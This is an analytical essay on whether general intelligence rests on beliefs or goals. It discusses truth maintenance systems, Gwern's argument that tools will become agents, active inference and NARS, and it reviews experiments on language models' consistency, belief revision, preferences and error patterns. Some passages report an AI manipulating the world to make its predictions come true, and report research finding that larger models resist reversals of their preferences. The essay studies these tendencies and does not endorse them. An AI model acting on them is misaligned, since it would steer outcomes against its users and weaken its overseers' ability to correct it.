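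So the reply needs accuracy plus a standard of relevance. Whether these amount to goals depends on what a system is allowed to do to meet them. Suppose the robot has to predict whether the shop door will be locked at noon. It could study the shopkeeper's habits, or it could lock the door itself. If accuracy is an outcome to achieve by any means, locking the door is a very good method. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, lists this among the dangers of systems that only answer questions, because changing the world can make it easier to predict.

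If accuracy is instead a standard for forming beliefs, locking the door doesn't count. The robot has to fit its prediction to the door, as the doctor fitted her chart to the patient, so accuracy in this sense has the direction of fit of a belief. Breadth is closer to a goal, because a system that lacks an answer has to act to get one, but the outcome it works towards is a state of its own beliefs. The triviality argument shows that consistency isn't enough, but not that a system needs goals about anything beyond its own knowledge.

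### Experiments and competition

Getting an answer can require action. If one of eight components in a row is faulty and spoils the signal from that point on, a system can find the fault in three measurements by repeatedly measuring the signal at the middle of the part that must contain it. Testing after each component in order may take seven.

1. Many truths come to light only through experiments.
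2. Choosing an experiment means comparing what different actions would achieve.
3. A system that compares and chooses actions in this way has goals.
4. So a system that learns well must have goals.

Doyle says that without goals there is no learning, "only computation". In his view, a program that applies its designer's algorithm to its designer's data learns only in the sense that a bank's computer learns your new balance. This is largely a choice about how to use the word "learning". A program can reach conclusions its designer never reached, even when the designer chose the subject.

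Anderson and Perlis make a more practical case with the example of a driverless vehicle in a desert race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. If it had known that it was supposed to be moving forward, and noticed that it wasn't, it could have begun to recover. A defender of beliefs can reply that the vehicle could have noticed the problem just by predicting that it would move, because staying still would then have created a conflict between two beliefs. But the vehicle could resolve that conflict by learning to predict that it will stay where it is, so it needs a goal to count being stuck as a failure.

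The argument does show that learning requires goals of some kind. The system with the eight components acts to find out where the fault is. A standard of relevance could rank its questions, but would not by itself make the system move a probe to answer them. The goal is still about the system's own knowledge, and the system could reach it without also having the goal of making the circuit work.

The argument from competition tries to show that goals about the world will follow. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the plan.

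Gwern's essay, most of which predates large language models, argues that agents will beat such tools in two ways. First, agents save the time people spend approving each step. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. Second, people may make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 teams increasingly won because a human on the opposing team made a mistake.

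The essay also claims that agents will learn better, because they can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. A trial whose results are examined as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed-size trial would use. In what it calls a trivial proof, the essay argues that an agent can match any tool by doing nothing except reporting its conclusions, and can do better where actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also doesn't establish how much the actions add, and choosing what to read next is very different from wanting something to happen in the world.

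*Tools want to become agents* argues instead that if a user asks a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent, because the tool may be the most capable resource available. The tool need not want to become an agent, since it only reports how to achieve the user's goal.

Since then, developers have built systems of both kinds. They first trained language models to predict existing text. Later they connected the models to web browsers and other software and trained them to complete tasks. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The book is an argument against building superhuman AI, but few people dispute the commercial motive. The essay's economic prediction has held up well,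 but it is about what people will pay for. Customers' preference for systems that act doesn't show that a system needs to act in order to have good beliefs.

The prediction about learning is harder to assess. Language models acquired a wide range of abilities by predicting existing text, without running experiments, which counts against the idea that a broad learner must choose its own data. But that text contains the results of experiments that people ran because they wanted to cure a disease or sell an engine, so the models could benefit from those goals without having them. If nobody has investigated a question, no such text exists, and someone or something has to collect new data.

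## What experiments on language models show

Language models are the most general AI systems built so far, and the two stages of their training roughly match the two views of intelligence. The first stage resembles truth maintenance: the model learns to predict text, and training adjusts its predictions to fit the text. This gives the model most of its broad knowledge. The second stage is closer to the goal-oriented view, because developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

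Reinforcement learning also teaches some models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and these models tend to do better when they can reason for longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) assert in *The Hot Mess of AI* that a language model doesn't steer towards any outcome until training makes it do so. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Most of the experiments below used finished models, so they rarely show which stage of training produced a result.

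### Rewording the question

In a TMS, two wordings of a question get the same answer as long as the problem solver links both to the same node. A language model has no such nodes and computes each answer from the words it receives.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how much a question's wording affects language models' answers. They took questions from two factual sets and two mathematical ones, and had a language model rewrite each question several times. Two automatic checks removed rewrites that had changed the meaning. People then compared about 1,250 of the remaining pairs of questions and judged 92 to 98% of them to have exactly the same meaning. The researchers gave every version to 13 models, with the usual randomness in output switched off.

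Rewording the questions hardly changed overall scores. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of one set of factual questions correctly in their original wording, and 38.4% when scored by its most common result across all the wordings. But the most common result differed from the original one for 14% of the questions, and the gains and losses almost cancelled out. For 30%, at least two wordings led to different results. On school mathematics problems, these figures fell to 3% and 15%. The smallest model did worst, with conflicting results on 48% of the mathematics problems.

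Some of these conflicts are not contradictions. The researchers graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that answered one wording and declined another counted as inconsistent. The grading also missed some real contradictions, because two different wrong answers received the same grade.

Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it. But a model that is guessing would also be right on some wordings and wrong on others. When models wrote their own rewordings before answering, GPT-4.1's score rose from 39.4% to 41.8%. The gain for a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, looks more like guessing than remembering. Its score rose from 2.7% to 4%, but its wrong answers also rose from 48% to 76% because it declined far fewer questions.

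Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent. The newest of the 13 models date from 2025, so current models may do better.

### Giving up a conclusion

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether models withdraw a conclusion when they should. A simple conversation might state that atools normally glow and that Kitylu is an atool, then ask whether Kitylu glows. Later messages add facts one at a time, and the model answers the question again after each one. The invented words matter because a model asked whether penguins can fly could answer from memory, without reasoning about exceptions.

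The added facts defeat assumptions, as the holiday announcement on the robot's radio did. The robot's problem solver also withdrew a premise when the shopkeeper unlocked the door. The test doesn't withdraw any premises, so it covers only half of what a TMS does.

The researchers ran nine models through 900 conversations. On questions about default rules, after GPT-5.1 had answered yes, it was right about 97% of the time when a new fact supported that answer but only 3.5% of the time when the new fact defeated it. The gap fell from 94 percentage points to 25 on questions about categories and their members, which the researchers consider structurally simpler.

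The default-rule conversations also included a question about whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. In the cases where GPT-5-mini should have changed its answer, it correctly labeled the new fact as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time, but correctly changed its answer only 20% of the time. A TMS can't fail this way, because a node goes OUT as soon as it loses its last valid justification.

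When Sadhu and colleagues asked the two questions in the opposite order, most of the models they retested became much worse at recognising that a fact weakened the conclusion. One fell from 97% to 26%. If a model's assessment depends this much on what it has just been asked, it may have no settled belief behind either answer. That makes it uncertain whether GPT-5-mini knew its conclusion was defeated and failed to act on it.

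Reasoning at length sometimes removes the problem. On default rules, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points without it and 1 point with it. The same trained model can therefore revise its conclusions well or badly depending on whether it writes out its reasoning first. However, GPT-5-mini, the only other model tested with reasoning, still had a gap of 67 points when it used it. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell whether people would have done better. According to *ArgGYM* (2026), a newer benchmark for this kind of reasoning, several earlier studies also report weaknesses in belief revision.

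### Editing one fact

Researchers can also change a fact inside a model by altering the numbers that training produced, a method called *knowledge editing*. This is difficult because one fact affects others. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of changing the American president from Biden to Trump. The first lady should change too, but the capital and the currency should stay the same.

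*SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. With two of the methods, including the one it introduces, the edited models always gave the new fact when a question used another name for its subject. But after an edit, models correctly answered only 19 to 26% of the questions whose answers followed logically from the new fact.

This result is weaker evidence about models than it seems, because models are not trained to handle edits to their weights, and a better editing method might update more of the dependent facts. It does show that the model has no separate mechanism that automatically updates what depends on a changed fact, which is the main job of a TMS.

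*ChainEdit* (2025) supplies part of that mechanism from outside the model. Suppose a researcher wants to change Alice's father to Carol in a model that has Rose as her mother. ChainEdit applies the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse. It queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets Mary, and then changes Alice's father to Carol and her mother to Mary in the same edit.

ChainEdit's rule that a person's mother is their father's wife acts like a justification in a TMS. Many people's mothers are not married to their fathers, and Doyle would have put such exceptions on an OUT-list. A TMS would also keep the justification, so that withdrawing the new father later would withdraw Mary as the mother too, whereas ChainEdit's example ends after the two edits.

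### Consistent choices

Some evidence on goals comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which found that language models' choices were surprisingly orderly. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders because some models favour whichever option comes first.

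They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the choices. Their method treats the utility of each outcome *x* as varying around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and gives the probability of choosing *x* over *y* as

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

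Larger models fitted this pattern better. Their preferences were also more transitive, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with the apple, banana and cherry. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires it to equal.

Shah objected that any behaviour fits some utility function, but that objection has less force here. Mazeika and colleagues fitted one utility function to each model's choices among fixed outcomes, then used it to predict further choices. Those predictions could have been wrong, and they were much less accurate for the smaller models.

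The researchers found two further signs that the utilities matter. They could estimate an outcome's utility from a large model's internal activity, which is some evidence of a stored ranking, though information can be present in a model without affecting what it does. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, though these answers are only statements of what a model would choose.

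Mazeika and colleagues found evidence bearing on whether a system tends to preserve its own preferences. They described futures in which a model's ranking of two outcomes had reversed. The larger the model, the more its choices went against reversals of its strongest preferences. They add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

### Do the preferences affect anything else?

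In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices may not support such a precise exchange rate. The question was which "state of the world" the model would prefer, and it didn't make clear that choosing one outcome prevents the other, so the model could have taken it to mean which of two pieces of news is better. The model also had to choose even if it would do nothing in a real case. Presenting the options in both orders helps to detect indifference, but it doesn't show how the model interpreted the question.

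Zhou and Ackerman tested whether such preferences affect a model's work in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first repeated the original procedure with seven newer models and got the same orderly choices. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcome at stake.

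| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other results show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. A person who cared about an outcome would probably work harder for it, so these rankings don't seem to function as goals in this setting.

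The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the stated consequences sometimes affected their writing. But Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, which would have left them no reason to work harder. And writing quality is only one behavior that preferences could affect. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations and the requests they refused.

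Numerical preferences are less orderly. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate what a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock should need about $10 to accept the clock in place of the lamp. The models' answers broke rules of this kind, and no single utility function could summarise them accurately. But the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the results are stronger evidence of inconsistent beliefs than of inconsistent goals.

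### Systematic and random errors

Consistent choices between short descriptions may not lead to consistent behaviour in a long task. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, raised this doubt in 2023 with a small survey. Five scientists he knew ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well their behaviour fitted a single set of goals. Within each of the four categories, the more intelligent something seemed, the less coherent it seemed. But the survey measured only the judges' opinions. They disagreed widely about coherence, and they may have found the behaviour of intelligent things incoherent just because it is harder to understand.

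Sohl-Dickstein is also an author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, which replaces the opinions with a measurement. Hägele and colleagues give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error has a systematic part, called *bias*, and a random part, called *variance*, which comes from differences between attempts. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has only bias. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose a small model's error of 10 consists of 8 from bias and 2 from variance, while a larger model's error of 2 is split equally. The larger model is much more accurate, but its error-incoherence is 50%, compared with 20% for the small model.

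The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every case, errors were more random on the questions that models reasoned about for longer. Those questions are usually harder, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, because errors were also more random in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, while accuracy was similar.

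This can be reconciled with the finding that reasoning at length makes models more consistent. Hägele and colleagues also found that a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of the models. More time to think can help a model on average, even if an unusually long attempt at a particular question is a sign that the model is having difficulty.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. This difference between easy and hard tasks may explain why *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* appear to disagree. A model can choose between two short descriptions by answering with one letter, but a programming task can take many steps, and random errors build up along the way.

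In a more artificial test, Hägele and colleagues trained models of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily. Averaging ten attempts cuts variance to about a tenth, but an AI system usually can't average actions it has already taken in the world.

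The researchers conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure supports a narrower claim, because random errors are evidence against a consistent wrong goal but not against a consistent right one. An archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the bullseye is still aiming at it, even though all her error is variance and none is bias. Errors on the multiple-choice questions may not concern goals at all, since a model that gives different answers to the same science question has unstable beliefs.

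Hägele and colleagues also believe that none of their tasks rewarded the wrong thing. When training does reward the wrong thing, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve. Their experiments therefore leave out one of the main ways a system might acquire a goal its makers didn't want.

### What would favour either view

None of these experiments compares how much beliefs and goals contribute to a model's abilities, and neither do the usual measures of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, it scores success at goals that somebody else has set. A model that fails a long programming task would get the same score whether it lost track of what it found out in the first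 hour or drifted towards a different aim.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could give two copies of one model equal amounts of training, teaching one to revise its beliefs, perhaps through conversations about invented words, and the other to keep to an assigned goal through long tasks. Whichever copy improved more on unfamiliar problems would show which ability currently adds more to the model's generality. The answer might change as models improve, because the weaker ability may be limiting the other.

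Such a test also needs to separate a model's beliefs from its preferences. If a model advises the doctor to withhold penicillin, it may consider an allergy likely or a reaction very bad. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues therefore ask a model for both its probabilities and its choice, then work out how bad each outcome would have to be for the choice to make sense. If the other antibiotic prolongs the illness by two days and the model puts the chance of an allergy at 1%, withholding penicillin makes sense only if a reaction is worse than 200 extra days of illness.

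Experiments could also test whether one ability can give rise to the other. The goal-centred view would gain support if a model trained only to complete tasks also became better at revising beliefs unrelated to those tasks. Qwen3-32B's improvement when it reasons at length is suggestive, but that result compares two ways of running the same trained model, not two kinds of training. To support the belief-centred view, a model trained only to keep its beliefs accurate and consistent would have to work harder for some outcomes than for others. Its training text would also have to contain no human preferences that it could copy.

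## Can goals be reduced to beliefs, or beliefs to goals?

A model trained only to keep its beliefs accurate might already have goals, if goals are a kind of belief. Perhaps wanting milk is just believing that it would be good to have some, or expecting to have some soon. Or perhaps beliefs reduce to goals, and a belief is whatever a system should adopt to meet the goal of being accurate. If either reduction works, the disagreement between the two views of intelligence is partly about words.

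### Wanting as believing good

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs and desires are separate, so that no belief requires a particular desire even in a perfectly rational person. David Lewis agreed with him, and in papers of 1988 and 1996 tried to refute an opposing view that he called the *desire-as-belief thesis*. On this view, a rational agent wants something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good:

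V(*A*) = P(*A*°)

Here V(*A*) is how much the agent wants *A* to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. *A*° is the statement that *A* would be good, and P(*A*°) is the probability the agent gives it.

Suppose a town council may build a bridge. You think there is a 50% chance that it will and, independently, a 50% chance that the bridge would be a good thing:

| | The bridge would be good | The bridge would not be good |
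|---|---|---|
| The council builds it | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The council doesn't build it | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Lewis assumed that learning that *A* is true doesn't change how much a rational agent wants it, an assumption now called *Invariance*. Together with the thesis, it implies that P(*A*°) equals P(*A*° | *A*), the probability that the bridge is good given that the council builds it. In the table both are 1/2. Then a councillor who knows the answers to both questions tells you that at least one of them is yes. This rules out the bottom right-hand cell and leaves three equally likely ones. The probability that the bridge is good rises to 2/3, but the probability that it is good given that the council builds it is still 1/2. According to the thesis, you now want the bridge to degree 2/3 but would want it only to degree 1/2 if you learned that the council was building it, which violates Invariance.

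Lewis concluded that nobody can satisfy the thesis while revising beliefs by the standard rules of probability, and he thought we should keep the rules. Several critics think we should give up Invariance instead. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using, which comes from Richard Jeffrey. In that theory, V(*A*) is usually understood as how welcome the news of *A* would be. On Jeffrey's scale, something you were certain of anyway has a value of 0, which gives

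V(*A*) × P(*A*) + V(not *A*) × P(not *A*) = 0

Suppose you prefer the bridge to no bridge by 2 units. If you think there is a 50% chance that the council will build it, the news that it will is worth 1 and the news that it won't is worth −1. If you are already 90% sure of the bridge, the good news is worth only 0.2 and the bad news −1.8. Once you are certain, the good news is worth nothing, although you still prefer the bridge by 2 units.

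Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, found a way to keep both the thesis and Invariance. They separate statements of fact, such as whether the council builds the bridge, from statements about what is good. If the agent treats the two kinds as independent and learns only facts, the thesis still holds. The councillor's remark causes trouble because it mixes the two. But facts often bear on what is good. When a doctor learns that a drug causes strokes, her desire for her patient to take it should weaken. Bradley and List think the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only complete descriptions of the facts, which would already include the strokes.

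Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that Lewis begged the question by treating *A* and *A*° as logically independent. Campbell makes this argument without disputing Invariance. He derives from the thesis itself that P(*A*°) must equal P(*H* | *A*), where *H* is the statement that something good happens. That probability already assumes *A*, so learning *A* can't change it, and the mismatch never arises. Lewis could have replied with his earlier proof that no statement's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way. Campbell accepts that this would be an argument against the thesis, but a different and more disputed one.

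The simple thesis has another fault, which doesn't depend on Invariance. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* imagines that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. Suppose you put the chance that rescuing Ann would be good at 90%, and the chance that rescuing both friends would be good at 95%. The thesis then makes the double rescue only about 6% more desirable than rescuing Ann alone. Most people would want the second rescue about as much as the first. The trouble is that the thesis treats goodness as all or nothing. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational agent wants things in proportion to how much good it expects from them:

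V(*A*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *i* × P(*G*<sub>*i*</sub> | *A*)

where *G*<sub>*i*</sub> is the statement that the world is good to degree *i*. This gives sensible answers about Ann and Bob. It isn't safe from proofs like Lewis's, though. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, showed that an agent can satisfy it together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

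Many of these proofs don't apply if the meaning of "good" depends on the agent's state of mind, much as the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) showed that this avoids Lewis's results, because he assumed that *A*° stays the same statement while the agent's beliefs change. Lewis had already considered this response and thought it too easy.

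Restating a desire as a belief about what is good does not reduce goals to beliefs if "the bridge would be good" means "I approve of the bridge", because that belief is about a desire the agent already has. Campbell's *H* has the same problem, since he allows it to differ between agents. Two agents who agree on every probability can then want different things because their versions of *H* differ, so *H* functions as a preference. Making goodness the same for everyone would be a real reduction, but rational agents with the same beliefs would then have to want the same things, and the orthogonality thesis would be false of them.

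Even the successful versions of the thesis fall short of a reduction. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* treats the thesis as a rule about how a rational agent's desires should match its beliefs, not as a claim that they are the same state. Such a rule preserves the important idea that a person can come to want something by becoming convinced that it is good, but it leaves out what turns the conviction into action. A programmer could give our robot's truth maintenance system (TMS) a node for "it would be good to have milk", with excellent justifications, and the node would be IN. But the robot would stay at home unless its problem solver had been built to act on such nodes.

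### Wanting as expecting

*Active inference*, a theory of the brain developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, includes the connection between beliefs and action. It holds that an organism tries to avoid surprising observations. The surprise of an observation is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the organism's model gives it. Someone who expects to be warm and finds herself cold can reduce her surprise by changing her expectation or by lighting a fire. In this theory, a preference is an expectation that she acts to fulfil instead of changing.

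To choose between plans, the agent gives each plan *π* a score called its *expected free energy*, and picks the plan with the lowest:

*G*(*π*) = −(expected information gain) − Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *q*(*o* | *π*) ln *p*(*o*)

Here *q*(*o* | *π*) is the probability the agent gives to observing *o* if it follows plan *π*, and *p*(*o*) is the probability its preferences give to *o*. Information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the world. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) notes that the literature has no agreed starting definition of *G*, but many papers use this form.

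Suppose an agent expects to be warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. Lighting a fire would make it warm with probability 0.8, and going up to the attic with probability 0.3. Ignoring information for the moment, the fire scores

−(0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1) = 0.54

and the attic, by the same calculation, 1.64. The units are *nats*, which measure information using natural logarithms. The agent lights the fire.

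Now suppose the agent's preferences concern only temperature, and the attic contains a map showing which of four equally likely places holds the agent's tools. Reading the map is worth ln 4, or 1.39 nats. This lowers the attic's score to 0.26, so the agent goes upstairs. The theory conveniently measures comfort and curiosity in the same units, so the agent needs no separate rule for deciding when to explore.

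By the test of direction of fit, however, the 0.9 is a goal. If the house has been warm on only three of the last ten evenings, a belief about how often it is warm should move towards 0.3, but the preference stays at 0.9 and the agent keeps lighting fires. In the same way, the doctor corrected the chart but kept the target of 79 kg. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* observes that in most cases the preferred probabilities remain constant while the agent runs, and differ from the probabilities it predicts.

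The agent's 90% prediction of warmth also behaves like a utility. Leaving information aside, a plan that made warmth certain would score 0.11, better than the 0.33 of a plan that delivered warmth exactly nine times in ten (lower scores are better). If the 90% were an ordinary prediction, the second plan would fit it better. In effect the agent maximises expected utility, with ln *p*(*o*) as the utility of each observation, and *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) describes this part of the score as an expected utility. We can also turn any list of utilities into probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility. The reduction therefore preserves the mathematics of preference, but it does so by putting the preferences into the model under another name.

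### The dark room

Critics have long objected that an agent that wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection in a conversation, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects. Sensations in a dark room are very predictable, but an agent whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.1 will get 2.30 nats of surprise from it and will leave as soon as it can. Animals that live in caves have evolved to expect the dark, and they stay there. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that some expectations may be innate, such as having enough water and blood sugar.

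This answers the objection, but Thornton, an information theorist, argues that it can make the theory true by definition. If the theory allows an agent any expectations at all, we can explain whatever it does by supposing that it expected to do that. If the agent has no such expectations, it should head for the dark room. Friston admits the tautology but says it is deliberate. He finds the same one in natural selection, where the survivors are those fit to survive. He denies that the explanation is circular, because an agent can compare how surprising its sensations are under different models and choose the best model. Clark, a philosopher, thinks the theory may be true and still leave much of the human mind to be explained by other means.

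Thornton's complaint closely resembles Shah's about utility functions, which can also fit any behaviour if we choose them after seeing it. In both cases, someone has to specify the expectations or utility functions in advance and see whether they predict what the agent does next.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead that an agent minimising expected free energy will leave the dark room out of curiosity. In our example, the value of the map in the attic outweighed a good deal of cold. But curiosity can't be the whole answer, because information gain shrinks as the agent learns, and once it has explored the house thoroughly, it has only its preferences to go by. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* also favours the original reply, that whether the agent leaves depends on whether dark rooms are part of its model of how it normally lives.

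*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* compares active inference with and without preferences. An agent without preferences is in its best state when its beliefs fit its surroundings, whereas an agent with preferences must also obtain the observations it prefers. Active inference therefore gives beliefs and goals a common form but still needs both.

### NARS and the desire to have milk

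Pei Wang's program NARS represents beliefs and goals in a common form. Each belief has a truth-value made up of two numbers. "Birds are animals" might have a frequency of 0.9, which means nine-tenths of the relevant evidence supports it, and a confidence of 0.8, which grows towards 1 as evidence accumulates. An event the system might bring about also has a *desire-value*. In *The self-organization of goals*, Wang defines the desire-value of a statement *S* as the truth-value of another statement, "*S* is desired". NARS can therefore use the same arithmetic to calculate truth-values and desire-values.

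Suppose our robot ran on NARS. Its owner gives it the goal of having milk, and it believes that going to the shop leads to having milk, so it derives the goal of going to the shop. It uses this derived goal to adjust the desire-value of going to the shop. Another goal, such as saving its battery, may count against the trip, so the robot goes only if the desire-value is high enough given all the goals it has considered.

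Beliefs in NARS shape the system's goals as well as the means of achieving them. NARS does not keep a derived goal tied to the goal it came from, so the robot may keep visiting the shop after its owner has given up milk. Wang calls this *goal alienation*. He thinks it explains why people play games and listen to music for their own sake, whatever purpose these activities once had. Two copies of NARS with the same original goals could therefore develop different goals if their experiences differ.

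Wang considers goal alienation inevitable in any truly intelligent system, because a system with limited resources can't always keep track of why it adopted each goal. That seems too strong. Pollock's OSCAR keeps the reasons for its plans, so a system may be able to keep some of its reasons even if it can't keep them all.

Every derived goal in NARS comes from a belief and an earlier goal, and the first goals come from the designer or user, however far later goals drift from them. The definition of desire-value doesn't reduce goals to beliefs either. The program pursues events with high desire-values, so "having milk is desired" has an effect that "having milk is expensive" lacks. If we removed that rule and kept the arithmetic, the program would still have well-supported beliefs about its desires, but it would not actually desire anything.

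Beliefs in NARS also depend on goals. According to *The self-organization of beliefs*, NARS organises its beliefs ultimately to connect its goals to its actions efficiently, rather than to form a "true description" of the world. It forgets beliefs that have low priority, and priority depends partly on how useful a belief has been. It may hold two different truth-values for one statement until it brings them together and pools their evidence. Usefulness therefore helps determine which beliefs survive, but a belief's truth-value still depends on evidence, not on the system's goals.

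### Believing as a way to be accurate

Philosophers who work on *epistemic utility* try to derive that respect for evidence from a goal. They treat accuracy as something to maximise and work out which beliefs would maximise it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the shop is open, and considers what probability *x* it would be best to have. By the Brier score, its expected penalty is

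0.7(*x* − 1)² + 0.3*x*² = (*x* − 0.7)² + 0.21

The expected penalty is smallest when *x* is 0.7, so the robot should keep its current belief. Becoming certain that the shop is open would raise it from 0.21 to 0.30.

The goal of accuracy can also explain why inconsistency is bad. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 60% to "the shop is open" and 60% to "the shop is not open". If the shop is open, the robot's penalties are 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52. The total is the same if the shop is shut. Had the robot given each statement 50%, the total would have been 0.50 in either case. The inconsistent beliefs are therefore less accurate whether the shop is open or shut, much as the agent with the fruit lost money whatever it thought of apples. This result is attractive for the goal-centred view because it makes consistency a means to an end.

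But this result depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose the penalty is the simple distance from the truth, so that a probability of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.3 if the statement is true and 0.7 if it is false. The robot's expected penalty is then 0.42 if it keeps its belief and only 0.30 if it becomes certain, so it should become certain on weak evidence. Under this measure, giving both statements 60% is also no worse than giving both 50%, since the two penalties always add up to 1. Most people would rightly reject the measure, but their reason would be an idea of how evidence ought to limit belief, which is what the goal was supposed to explain.

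The calculation of the expected penalty also starts from the robot's 70%. An agent can use a goal of accuracy to decide whether to keep or change a belief only if it already has some beliefs, just as NARS can derive a goal only from an earlier goal. The argument about inconsistency avoids this problem because it compares the penalties in every possible case without using probabilities, but it gives no reason to prefer one consistent set of beliefs over another.

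Treating accuracy as a goal can also justify sacrificing accuracy in one belief to gain more in others. Suppose a rich man offers to pay for ten experiments if a doctor will sincerely believe, against the evidence, that his tonic cures baldness. Each experiment would settle a question on which her confidence is now 50%, and so remove a penalty of 0.25, or 2.5 in all. The false belief would add a penalty of at most 1. If accuracy is an outcome to be achieved by any means, she should believe in the tonic, assuming she can. Yet she has no evidence that it works, and a colleague who pointed this out would not accept the ten experiments as an answer. The philosopher can forbid the trade by judging each belief only by its own accuracy, given the evidence. But accuracy is then a standard that beliefs have to meet, rather than a goal that explains why they have to meet it.

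### When choices fit two different minds

Even if beliefs and goals are distinct, an observer may be unable to separate them by watching what an agent chooses. Suppose two farmers, Maria and Paul, must each plant one of two crops, whose yields in tonnes depend on the weather:

| | Dry year | Wet year |
|---|---|---|
| Sorghum | 6 | 2 |
| Rice | 3 | 7 |

Maria thinks that dry and wet years are equally likely. But people go hungry in dry years, so a tonne of grain matters twice as much to her then. Paul cares equally about grain in any year and thinks a dry year is twice as likely as a wet one. Their expected utilities are:

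| | Maria | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Sorghum | ½ × 2 × 6 + ½ × 1 × 2 = 7 | ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 4.67 |
| Rice | ½ × 2 × 3 + ½ × 1 × 7 = 6.5 | ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 7 = 4.33 |

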